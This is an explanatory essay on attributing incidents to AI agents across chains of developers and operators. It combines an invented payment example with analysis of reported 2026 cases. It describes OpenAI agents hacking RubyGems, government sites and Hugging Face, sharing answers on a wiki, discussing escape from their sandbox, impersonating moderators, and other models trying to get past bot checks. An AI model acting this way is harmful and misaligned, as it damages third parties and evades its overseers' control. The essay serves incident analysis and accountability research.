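# Attribution errors in reporting incidents that span several AI systems and operators

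## What it means to attribute an incident to an AI system

Much of the research on AI incidents borrows a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Under this definition, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of "one or more AI systems" leads, "directly or indirectly", to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. The broad wording is useful because an event can qualify as an AI incident before anyone has worked out which system did what, or on whose behalf.

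To attribute an incident is to claim that a particular person, model, operator, component or organisation produced it or contributed to it. The claim is usually easy to make when a chatbot gives one bad answer to one question. It is harder to make about an agent, which is an AI model run in a loop with tools so that it can take actions as well as produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans, the software around it turns the plan into an action such as a web search or a purchase, and the result comes back to the model as new input. An incident can therefore span many steps. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main difference between agents and other AI systems for incident reporting, because a single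 input and output may no longer be enough to describe an incident.

Agents can also be part of an agent chain, in which agents, models, tools and services, often run by different organisations, pass tasks or data to one another. The structure is older than agents. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, give the example of a thermostat that runs on data from a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that other people own. If the house freezes, the thermostat may have worked perfectly, and the fault may lie elsewhere in the chain.

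### A payment that goes wrong

In an invented case, Marta asks the assistant on her phone to pay a roofer's €400 invoice. The company that sells the assistant runs it on a model from Developer A. The assistant looks up the bank details on the roofer's web page, but someone has tampered with the page so that it shows a stranger's account number. The assistant passes the job, with that number, to an agent that a payment company runs on a model from Developer B. The payment agent calls a bank's transfer tool, and the money goes to the stranger.

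Developers A and B built the models. The assistant company and the payment company are the operators, the organisations running the agents when the incident occurred (databases and laws often say "deployer"). The bank is a tool provider because it supplies a function that an agent can call. Marta is both the user and the harmed party. If the assistant had drawn on her employer's account, the employer would have lost the money and been the harmed party instead.

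Marta's chain also leaves out the evaluation contractor, a firm that a developer hires to test its models. Suppose Developer A had hired one to test how an assistant handles altered pages, and the test had reached a live bank by mistake. If the contractor was running the agent, the contractor was the operator, and there was no customer.

These are roles, and one organisation can hold several. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, OpenAI was both developer and operator, because the agent came out of the company's internal evaluation. A private person can be an operator too. If Marta had installed an agent on her laptop and connected it to a model through her own account, she would have been both user and operator. The company that hosts a model may also differ from the one that built it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues,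 2026) calls the host the "vendor", and includes firms that serve open-source models developed by others.

### Five levels of attribution

"Who did it?" can ask at least five different things about Marta's €400.

| Level | Question | Correct answer here | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or machine | Did a person or a program send the transfer? | A program | Login and approval records |
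| Model | Which model issued the transfer call? | Developer B's | The payment company's model logs |
| Operator | Who was running that agent? | The payment company | Account records |
| Step or component | Where did the chain first go wrong, once the page was false? | The assistant accepted the account number without checking it | Both companies' traces, joined together |
| Answerability | Who must answer to Marta for the loss? | Perhaps the assistant company, if it promised to confirm new payees with her | Contracts and law |

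These answers are all correct, but they differ. The headline "Developer B's AI sends customer's money to stranger" would be accurate about the model, but most readers would take it as a statement about who is to blame. Many wrong attributions seem to follow this pattern, in which somebody has decent evidence at one level but states a conclusion at another.

The answers also depend on which act an investigator asks about. If the question is about the reading of the web page instead of the transfer, the model is Developer A's and the operator is the assistant company. An attribution that names neither the act nor the level is hard to check.

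Other writers divide attribution differently. Reid and colleagues separate causal attribution, which asks which agent caused an outcome, from principal attribution, which asks who authorised the agent. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the verdict an auditor would want to reach, which has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, the responsible component or chain of components, and a guarantee that nobody has altered the evidence. The policy part has three possible results: comply, violate and undecidable. Suppose the assistant company's policy says that the assistant must ask Marta before it pays anyone new, but its log has no field for confirmations. Then nobody can tell from the log whether the assistant broke the policy, however many other events the log contains. "Undecidable" should also be an option at the factual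 levels of attribution, though public accounts of incidents rarely use it.

### Common errors

Real cases exist of each of the errors below. Marta's payment is enough to show how they arise.

- Machine activity passes for human activity, or the reverse. Chocron and colleagues describe a romance-scam agent that talks to hundreds of victims, each of whom sees only a persona. In the other direction, a thief who logs in with the payment agent's credentials leaves entries that look like the agent's own.
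- Someone names a model because the agent named itself. Such self-identification is only text, or a tag in a web request, and without independent verification it proves little: whoever configures the agent can make it give another company's name.
- An account confuses the developer with the operator. "Developer B's agent" sounds as if Developer B was running it. Incident forms can invite the mistake: the OECD framework that Perset and colleagues present has a single field for organisations that "developed and/or deployed" the system.
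- Separate groups of agents become one, or one cause becomes several. Two unrelated operators may rent the same model and trouble the same website in the same week. Conversely, a single operator can appear as a crowd. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues.
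- The last component in the chain takes the blame. Nian and colleagues give the case of a log that records one agent's call to an outside service and omits the agent that started the task. Marta's bank would see the payment company in just this way.
- An account names one culprit where several contributed. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that every component may perform as expected while the incident arises from their interaction, in which case a search for the faulty part will either fail or settle on an innocent one.
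- A tentative finding turns into a fact on its way from one text to the next. The headline in Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, applies "reveals" to further past cases and "suggests" to the possibility that the agents were still active in recent weeks. A reader who remembers only the first verb has upgraded the second claim.

### Cause and responsibility

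The altered page, the assistant's failure to check it, the payment agent's call, the bank's transfer tool and Marta's own request are all but-for causes, because Marta would have kept her money if any one of them had been absent. Yet few people would hold her responsible for making the request. Formal tests of causation can distinguish between such causes more precisely, but even a perfect ranking would not settle who should pay.

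Legal or moral responsibility depends on duties and knowledge as well as causes. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing it according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, and calls giving one member of the chain responsibility for the whole "doctrinally incoherent". In Marta's case, the bank and the assistant company were both causes, but their responsibility differs because the bank had no reason to suspect the account number, while the company controlled whether its product checks new payees.

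In ordinary commerce, too, a party can cause an incident without being at fault. Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer whose procurement agent may spend up to $20,000. Midway through a negotiation, the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. The seller's agent is a but-for cause of that deal but did nothing wrong. The fault lies in how the buyer set up its own permissions.

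Dividing responsibility could, however, let every actor avoid it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that supply-chain actors may take responsibility only for the components they directly control and ignore harm elsewhere. *No One to Blame* (2026) distinguishes two ways accountability disappears. It can be spread across teams and companies until no single actor is answerable, or actors can push it onto others. These problems call for different remedies, because allocating roles more clearly might fix the first, but a company that deflects blame may already know its role.

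Wording can help deflect responsibility. After the Hugging Face intrusion, in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) objected to the word "rogue". They argued that an investigation that studies the model's behaviour but neglects the design environment and management's decisions may end up building the company's defence for it. This is an opinion article written partly for regulators, but the point applies to the levels of attribution above. "The agent did it" can correctly answer whether a human or a machine acted without establishing who is answerable. An AI system cannot suffer a sanction, so the answerable party has to be a person or an organisation.

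Philosophers have asked whether there is always someone to hold responsible. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing agents, traces the debate to Andreas Matthias, who argued that learning systems open a "responsibility gap" between a harm and anyone accountable for it. Later work split this into four gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (roughly, people's sense that preventing the harm is their job). The system in *AUDITA* addresses culpability and public accountability by producing the evidence that both require. That seems a fair estimate of what evidence can do. Nian and colleagues similarly argue that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable. Good records are necessary for holding someone to account, but somebody still has to act on them.

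### Why chains make attribution harder

No party holds the whole record. Marta has a bank statement, the bank has a valid request from the payment company, and the payment company has a message from the assistant with an account number in it. Only the assistant company's log could show which web page the number came from, and the roofer may have repaired the page by the time anyone checks it.

Chocron and colleagues describe the same split between the harmed party and the company hosting the model. The harmed party sees the actions and the network traffic, but not the account behind them. The host has detailed logs tied to accounts, but no efficient way to use an outside complaint to find the right session among the many running at once. In the Hugging Face case, they write, the attack was attributed only when Hugging Face's reconstruction of it was connected with OpenAI's separate investigation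 of odd activity in one of its evaluations. Although OpenAI was the operator, it did not immediately recognize its agent's role. Stimson (2026) relayed a report of the delay in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

Some of the missing information is in the prompts, the standing text that tells a model how to behave. Each company in a chain can add its own prompt, and according to *Position is Power* (2025) each can see only what it added. Cobbe and colleagues call the general problem the "accountability horizon", meaning that an actor may understand little about other actors even one or two steps away.

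Identity checks are not always enough to attribute an incident. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes chains in which every participant presents a valid identity at every hop, but the link back to the task a human authorised is still lost. The paper cites, with the appropriate caveat "if representative", an industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all environments.

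Joining the records would not always be enough either. Reid and colleagues list three ways causal attribution fails: the record is incomplete, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify, or no decisive step exists because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. They call the first two a matter of better record-keeping. This seems optimistic for the second, since they describe the record as already complete.

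The same model may also run under many operators. Providers rent out access to it over the internet, and their customers build it into many different products. Cobbe and colleagues found in 2023 that providers typically made few if any checks on who those customers were or what they intended. So even if Marta's bank proved that Developer B's model had issued the transfer call, it would only have narrowed the search to everyone who rents that model. Agents that people host themselves may carry no verifiable identity.

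Identifying the operator also does not establish which models were used. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who combined Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. A report that named only one developer would have omitted one of the two models, while a report that named both might have suggested that there were two attackers.

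## Investigations from public traces

In 2026 several groups of outside researchers attributed incidents to AI agents they had never seen run. They worked from traces, the records an agent's activity leaves behind, on websites that happened to keep them public.

Four kinds of site supplied most of the evidence. A wiki keeps the text and time of each edit, with some label for the editor. A package registry, a public library of code, keeps each package with its name, declared author and upload date. A URL scanner is a security service that opens a web address on someone's behalf and publishes a report on what it found. A web archive saves copies of pages on request, filed under the exact address and time of the request. Nobody designed these records for tracing agents. Each record covers only what passed through one site and leaves out the agent's instructions, the account behind it and the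 model's reasoning.

To attribute public traces to a company, researchers have to decide that a batch of activity came from machines, that the items in it belong together, and that something about the batch points to a particular developer or operator. They often make the last decision by comparing the batch with one that a company has already admitted to. If the batch mixes two unrelated groups of agents, evidence that correctly identifies the company behind one group can lead researchers to misattribute the other.

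The search can be fairly simple. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues looked for agents on the open web (*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, 2026). They asked the AI model Kimi K3 which kinds of website agents might be able to write on, and its list included early wikis (Willison, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, 2026). After they published what they found on one such wiki, volunteers joined the search and kept finding more sites (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026).

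### The RubyGems packages

On 11 and 12 May 2026, newly created accounts flooded RubyGems, the standard registry for the Ruby programming language, with junk packages. RubyGems closed sign-ups on 12 May and reopened them on 16 May. Many of the packages fetched public committee calendars and agendas from the websites of London councils and stored the pages inside new packages. Others probed RubyGems for weaknesses.

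The security writers who covered the flood that week did not name a culprit. In *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, Edwards (2026) offered four possible explanations: registry spam, a proof-of-concept worm, an automated scraper that used RubyGems for storage, or a deliberate test of registry abuse. Kovacs wrote of "threat actors" and bot accounts in *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*. Mend.io, a security company whose staff helped with the clean-up, referred to a single actor in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* and wrote, "Someone planned this." None of them mentioned an AI agent or company.

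No innocent company took the blame in May, but people with good evidence misjudged whether a human or a machine had done the work. Edwards, who had the packages to study, took one careful choice of file-writing command as a sign of "confident, experienced Ruby authorship". Edwards also thought the campaign used three separate access keys so that it could continue if RubyGems revoked one. Both readings are sensible if a person wrote the code, but a language model writes fluent Ruby without having practised it, and many agents working in parallel might each pick up a key without anyone having planned a backup. Of the four guesses, the automated scraper was the closest. Mend.io's "single actor" was arguably right about the operator and wrong about the number of agents.

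Reports also disagreed about who the target was. Maciej Mensfeld, who works for Mend.io and is also on the RubyGems security team, posted on 12 May that the packages were "mostly targeting us". Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* named Mend.io as the main target. But Mensfeld's post was about an attack on RubyGems, so "us" almost certainly meant the registry, which is how Kovacs reported it.

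Four months later, on 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that they believed "internal OpenAI agents" had authored the packages. They traced the earliest package to 5 May and counted more than 2,000 submissions on 11 and 12 May, another 5 packages later that month, and 83 on 18 June.

Kitts and colleagues ran some of the packages through Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, which rated them 100% AI-generated. They note that this is evidence of a swarm of agents but not of OpenAI's involvement. Even the claim about a swarm goes further than the result supports, since a person can have a model write the code and then upload it with an ordinary script. For the link to OpenAI, they rely partly on names. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen gave "oai" as the author, and one listed a contact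 address beginning with "openai".

Chance does not explain the hundreds of package names that contain "oai". A random string of twelve letters has about one chance in 1,760 of containing those three in a row, so chance would produce about one case among 2,000 such names. Most of the listed names also have "oai" at the start, where someone would put a prefix. One possible exception is "fooaid503724d", which may just be "foo", a programmer's stock placeholder, followed by something else. The names are good evidence that the packages were labelled "oai" on purpose, but weaker evidence about who labelled them.

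Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a blog post that takes its title from the report, gave more weight to a different clue. The packages retrieved the same sort of material as the agents on the German wiki had, using similar tricks, and OpenAI had by then confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. This weighting is reasonable, although the comparison is strong almost entirely because of that earlier confirmation. The two investigations were also not independent, because Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx also wrote the wiki report, with a fourth author.

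OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems attribution the same day. In Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026), a spokesperson said that the company's agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", apparently during a training run. The statement confirms that OpenAI was the operator, but leaves open whether the company accepts the researchers' account of what the agents did, in particular their finding that some packages tried to steal users' access keys. Kitts and colleagues, who had only the public packages and conversations with the affected sites as evidence, do not know whether the attempt worked.

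The size of the incident is also unsettled. Edwards was tracking 155 packages and versions, RubyGems removed more than 500 packages, Kitts and colleagues counted over 2,000 submissions, and Mend.io reported tens of thousands. Some of the difference must come from counting different things. But if Mend.io's figure is right, the September analysis covers only some of the uploads, and the claim that the same agents were responsible for the rest is an inference from timing.

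### The German wiki

Von Arx and colleagues had published their report a week earlier, on 4 September. It concerned DSE wiki, a German-language site for software developers that people had edited only twenty times in ten years. There and on a few similar sites, they found about 18,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were answering timed rounds of web look-up questions and used the wiki to share answers with each other. The agents first wrote to the wiki on 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June and stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from some edits on 1 and 2 July.

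A dormant wiki is a convenient place to study agents because it has almost no human traffic that could be confused with theirs. It was easy to tell that these posts came from machines, but identifying whose machines they were took more work.

The investigation began with how the agents identified themselves. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 distinct self-given names, but the number of agents may be very different, because an agent can change its name and two agents can pick the same one. Von Arx and colleagues also report that the agents impersonated the site's moderators, so the agents' statements there about who they are deserve some caution.

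According to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from network addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure. OpenAI uses this cloud service heavily, but so do many other companies, so the figure alone does little to identify the operator. The visits to the wiki were stronger evidence. Addresses that the researchers connect with OpenAI first appeared there on 21 June, one day before the agents stopped, and thirty-three such addresses visited on 26 June.

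Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI had found the message board and probably intervened. A visit followed by a stop suggests the agents' operator, because staff at another AI company might visit the site out of curiosity but could not switch the agents off. However, this sequence happened only once, and the later edits on 1 and 2 July are slightly hard to reconcile with a complete shutdown.

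The self-identification also could prove less than the address evidence. An agent that calls itself OpenAI's might be a customer's agent running on a rented OpenAI model. The researchers claimed that these were internal OpenAI agents, which an agent's name cannot establish. The staff visits could establish it, as could confirmation from the company. OpenAI at first would not say whether the agents were its own, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). Ars Technica called the attribution an educated guess and added that OpenAI later confirmed it.

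Von Arx and colleagues also believe that the wiki swarm was "probably" distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July. The two would be easy to confuse, since both belonged to OpenAI and were active in May and June. A reader who confused them would have the right operator but the wrong incident, and might look for the cause of the July intrusion in a set of web look-up questions. ICTbusiness reported the distinction but omitted the "probably".

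### What a data explorer lets readers check

The wiki report came with a data explorer, a public website for browsing the traces. Readers can sort the agents' edits by day, wiki page or the name the agent gave, and download the whole collection. Willison turned the download into a 68-megabyte database that anyone can search.

Because the traces are public, readers can check much of the argument. They can see whether the agents called themselves OpenAI's, how often they did so, and whether a quoted message means the same thing in context. The daily counts show the fall in activity on 22 June. Readers could also notice things the researchers missed, and Von Arx and colleagues invited them to do so.

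The explorer contains only what the researchers judged to be agent activity, plus the moderators' deletions, so a reader can look for human posts included by mistake but not for agent posts left out. It also omits the visits from OpenAI-related addresses, which count as human traffic, so the download cannot confirm the best public evidence about the operator. Some pages no longer exist anywhere. The wiki saves only edits of more than 64 characters, and the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from what remained. Removing personal information was necessary but took away further detail.

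Collections from scanners and archives are easier to verify in one respect, because they can link to the stored request on a site that the researchers do not control. Readers then mainly have to trust that the researchers grouped the records correctly. A page headed "agent activity" applies that label to every row, whether the evidence for that row is strong or weak.

### Transluce's graded claims

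Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published two reports in September 2026 that separate strong attributions from weak ones. On 23 September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, released tens of thousands of queries that agents had apparently sent through urlquery.net, a URL scanner. Their timeline separates higher-confidence from moderate-confidence evidence. They treat records from 6 March 2026 onwards as good evidence of agent activity. They give less weight to bursts of requests from November 2025, because those attempts are simpler and they are less sure that the same agents made them, although the requests went to the same sources as later ones.

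The report also describes failed attempts to hack three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the wiki swarm because of shared targets, tactics and timing, but don't link the New Mexico attempt. They call the link direct, which seems a strong word for a resemblance, though the resemblance is close. Some of the wiki pages had names built from "DataUSA", and activity on the scanner collapsed on the same day as activity on the wiki.

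On the day of publication, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues wrote that these intrusions were "likely overlapping" with the incident they had found. They were right to be cautious, because a company can confirm one act while researchers describe another on a neighbouring site.

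A week later, on 30 September, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents had used Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive, to send more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site holding school statistics on 17 June. More than 10,000 of the requests contained a tag beginning with "oai".

The researchers also inferred the agents' task. DeepSearchQA, Google's public set of search questions for testing AI systems, includes one that asks which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to students reported as victims of race-related harassment in the 2017–2018 school year. The requests used the site's codes for that year, that kind of bullying and those states, and 99.6% of the tagged requests fitted this pattern. The match makes it very likely that the agents had an ordinary research task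 and that the one crude hacking attempt among the requests was not part of it.

But only about one request in twenty carried the tag. The case for including the rest is that they arrived together and were for the same things. That argument is convincing for a single site on a single day but would be less so for a whole summer.

The same report covers 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, all associated with divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of them included some kind of attack. Cable and colleagues "do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI". They list what the requests have in common with activity they do attribute to the company: the same archive, a similar period, a determined search for obscure facts, and some probing for weaknesses. They evidently found these similarities of method and timing insufficient for attribution. The report's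 title also names only "AI Agents", whereas Kitts and colleagues named OpenAI in their title and included "we believe" only in the text.

### A fleet labelled Claude

In the next case, anyone who accepted the agents' labels would have named the wrong company. *We found a Chinese agent fleet* (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary report of 4 October by a volunteer group called the Swarmchasers, described agents that were collecting data from Amap, a Chinese map service, on which entrance people use when they navigate to a park, museum, zoo or hospital. The agents had started on 28 September, and by 4 October they accounted for 1,810 reports on urlquery.net in one day, covering 213 places.

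Some runs called themselves Claude, the name of Anthropic's models. A "claude" label appeared on 211 reports, 202 of them on 4 October, when they made up about one in nine of the day's reports. Perez and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the fleet was "almost certainly not Claude". They matched the agents' code to the models Tencent Hy4 and Zhipu GLM. The code ran on Tencent Cloud in Hong Kong, behind a proxy named "hysandbox-ats". The agents collected results in temporary online inboxes, and fourteen of the fifteen that the researchers could read had also been set up from Tencent Cloud. Tags written late in the day by universal time already had the next day's date, as they would in China.

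They concluded that the fleet was "likely from Tencent Hy". The use of Tencent Cloud is weak evidence for this because anyone can rent space there, and the date shows only what time zone somebody had set. The proxy's name is more specific, because "hy" followed by "sandbox" looks like an internal label for testing Hy models, though it is only text, like the Claude label, and doesn't prove the connection. The code fitted models from two different developers. The evidence that the models weren't Claude therefore seems stronger than the evidence for any one alternative, and the operator is easier to guess than the model. It is unclear why the Claude label appeared. The models may have picked up the name from Claude's writing in their training data, or somebody may have put it in their instructions.

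Timing nearly produced another false clue. At 03:33 on 5 October, a third party left a note in one of the fleet's inboxes telling the operator about the report. The last tagged request came 38 minutes later, but the fleet returned at noon and kept using the same inbox until it was full. Without that later activity, the timing could have suggested that the operator had read the note and stopped. Perez and colleagues found that the agents opened new inboxes because of the limit, not the note. A pause the day after OpenAI's visits to the wiki is stronger evidence, mainly because OpenAI later confirmed that it was the operator.

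The paper also uses "fleet" rather than "swarm" because the investigation found no sign that the agents communicated. It states that one run, at the Shanghai Museum, was linked to the fleet only by inference, since that run had neither a tag nor an inbox.

### Other models, and unknown ones

Nearly all the cases published in September pointed to OpenAI. The company's agents may have been responsible for most of the activity, but agents that write "oai" into their requests are also much easier to find than agents that leave no such marker, and researchers who start from a confirmed OpenAI case will tend to find more OpenAI cases. Fortune (2026), reporting on other affected sites, used the phrase "seemingly built by OpenAI", which names the apparent developer but not the operator.

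In a post of 14 October, indexed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a volunteer names five models: MiniMax's M3 and M2.7, Zhipu's GLM 5 and 5.2, and xAI's Grok 4.5. All had tried to get past registration or bot checks on a US Environmental Protection Agency site during runs of public benchmarks. The post does not establish that any of them succeeded, and the model names do not identify who was running the benchmarks.

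Two other posts carry the note "Model and operator unknown". The post from 4 October traces two attempts to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a public exam for AI systems, about a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. The post from 14 October covers searches through five archives of historical newspapers, which its author describes only as a "possible" new agent task. Both posts identify the kind of task but leave the model and operator undetermined, much as Nian and colleagues allow an auditor to return a verdict of "undecidable".

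No one appears to have withdrawn any of the attributions to OpenAI, and the company confirmed the two largest. The RubyGems attribution changed most, from unnamed human attackers to OpenAI agents. Nobody had been accused by name, but Ruby developers spent the summer with the wrong idea of what had happened. The "claude" labels never led to a published accusation because the people who found them checked the code before writing about them.

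### What each clue supports

Investigators in these cases use the same few clues in different combinations. They can use each clue to answer some questions about who acted, but it is nearly useless for others.

| Clue | What it can support | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | The developer, weakly | Models give wrong names, and whoever configures an agent can choose one |
| Tag in a name or request | That items belong together; the operator, if the tag is rare | One script can write thousands of tags, and others can copy them |
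| Task match | That a machine acted, and what it was trying to do | Anyone can run a public benchmark, and its author may have no part in the run |
| Hosting | The operator, if only one company uses the machines | Cloud companies rent to everybody, and relays hide where traffic began |
| Timing | That items belong together; the operator, if activity responds to that company's actions | Separate groups of agents are often active in the same weeks |
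| Tactics | That items belong together, weakly | Different models find the same methods, and published methods spread |
| Company confirmation | The operator, and usually the developer | A statement may cover fewer acts than the researchers describe |

Task match deserves particular care because it can seem to identify the operator when it shows only the purpose of the requests. The Department of Education requests fitted one DeepSearchQA question almost perfectly, so the researchers could infer a great deal about their purpose. A careless reader might blame Google because it wrote the question, but OpenAI, a university or a hobbyist could also have set an agent to answer it. If only one company had ever used a particular set of questions, a match would be nearly conclusive evidence that it was the operator, provided that outsiders could find out what the questions were.

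A company's confirmation is the best clue to who the operator was, since an admission is usually against the company's interests. But a refusal to comment means very little, as OpenAI's first response to the wiki report illustrates, and a denial may be honest but wrong if the company has not finished searching its logs.

The model is usually harder to identify than the company. "Oai" abbreviates a company's name, so even a reliable "oai" tag could not distinguish one OpenAI model from another. Code style might distinguish them, as Perez and colleagues tried to show, but they found a match with two models. None of these clues shows who is accountable or at which step things first went wrong. To find that step, an investigator would need the agents' instructions and reasoning, which Von Arx and colleagues and Kitts and colleagues both say they lacked.

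### How far a clue should move the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare clues. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true, as estimated before considering the clue, by the ratio of how often the clue appears when the claim is true to how often it appears when the claim is false. A clue that nearly always accompanies a company's agents therefore does not help show that those agents were involved if it accompanies everyone else's agents just as often.

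The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers find a batch of strange requests in a web archive and wonder whether Company X was running the agents. From what they know about who runs agents at this scale, they start with a 20% probability that it was, or odds of 1 to 4. They then see that the agents used the archive to fetch government statistics, a tactic that appears in 90% of Company X's batches but also in 60% of other operators' batches. Next they find a rare tag, which appears in 30% of Company X's batches and 0.3% of the others.

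| Evidence so far (invented numbers) | Ratio for the new clue | Odds for Company X | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| Common tactic | 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5 | 0.375 to 1 | 27% |
| Common tactic and rare tag | 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100 | 37.5 to 1 | 97% |

The tactic changed the probability by only seven points, even though it was present in nine out of ten of the company's batches. The tag was absent from most of those batches, but finding it was nearly conclusive and would have brought the researchers to 96% even without the tactic. The Canadian requests resemble the middle row, since the reasons for connecting them with OpenAI were similar methods in a similar period. On numbers like these, Cable and colleagues were right to hold back.

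The 0.3% is the main concern because it has to cover everyone except Company X, including customers who rent its models and whose agents may describe themselves as the company's own. It could also rise. If other operators copy the tag, or their models learn it from published examples, until it appears in 5% of their batches, the ratio falls from 100 to 6 and the final probability drops from 97% to 69%. Something like this could happen to "oai", which was in the news in September. Code does spread this way. Perez and colleagues found that agents in the Tencent-hosted fleet reused one another's programs, in each case after the source had become public on urlquery.net.

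Researchers also have to avoid counting one clue many times. Ten thousand requests with the same tag may come from one line in a script, in which case they are about as much evidence as one request. Matches in targets, tactics and timing can also share a single cause. Two unrelated operators who run the same benchmark in the same week will send their agents to the same websites, where the agents may well hit the same obstacles and respond alike. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for targets, tactics and timing as if they were independent would then make the two operators look like one.

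## Investigations with access to private records

A developer's logs can fill many of the gaps in public traces. They may include the prompt, every action the agent took, and its chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working out what to do next. They also link each action to a particular model and test run. But the company under investigation usually owns these records and decides who may read them.

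### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face published the first account of the break-in, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It wrote that an "autonomous AI agent system" had driven the attack from end to end. The company analysed a log of more than 17,000 events with an AI model on its own machines, because the safety filters on commercial models had blocked the material.

Hugging Face was right that the intruder was a machine, but it did not know which model the agents used or who was running them. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Both guesses were wrong, and both assumed a hostile outsider. That assumption was reasonable, and nothing in Hugging Face's own log ruled it out.

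On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes how the two companies discovered they were investigating the same event. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems on 19 July. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

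Two unrelated intruders are unlikely to hold the same secret keys, so this was much stronger evidence than a resemblance in tactics.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that "a combination of OpenAI models" had been responsible for the Hugging Face breach during an internal test. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and described the other as a more capable "pre-release" model. Axios' headline, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), reduced the two models to one. A week later OpenAI added that the unnamed model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, although "pre-release" had suggested a product on its way to customers. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that changing an account in this way is not a failure as long as the corrections are dated, as OpenAI's were.

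The August report attributes most of the intrusion to the research prototype and a handful of acts to GPT-5.6 Sol. It also describes a third model, whose agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI treats the activity against its own systems as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. The attack on Hugging Face therefore involved two models, and at least one more was involved in other activity that month.

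OpenAI's logs also contained warnings. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into target programs using a specified weakness. On 27 June an alert led responders to agents using an internal store of software packages as an improvised message board. The responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the store, so they took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

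Some OpenAI staff had made an accurate attribution two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but no one acted on it in time. OpenAI writes that the significance of the message board was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

### METR's investigation

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its findings on the same day as OpenAI. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits for the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

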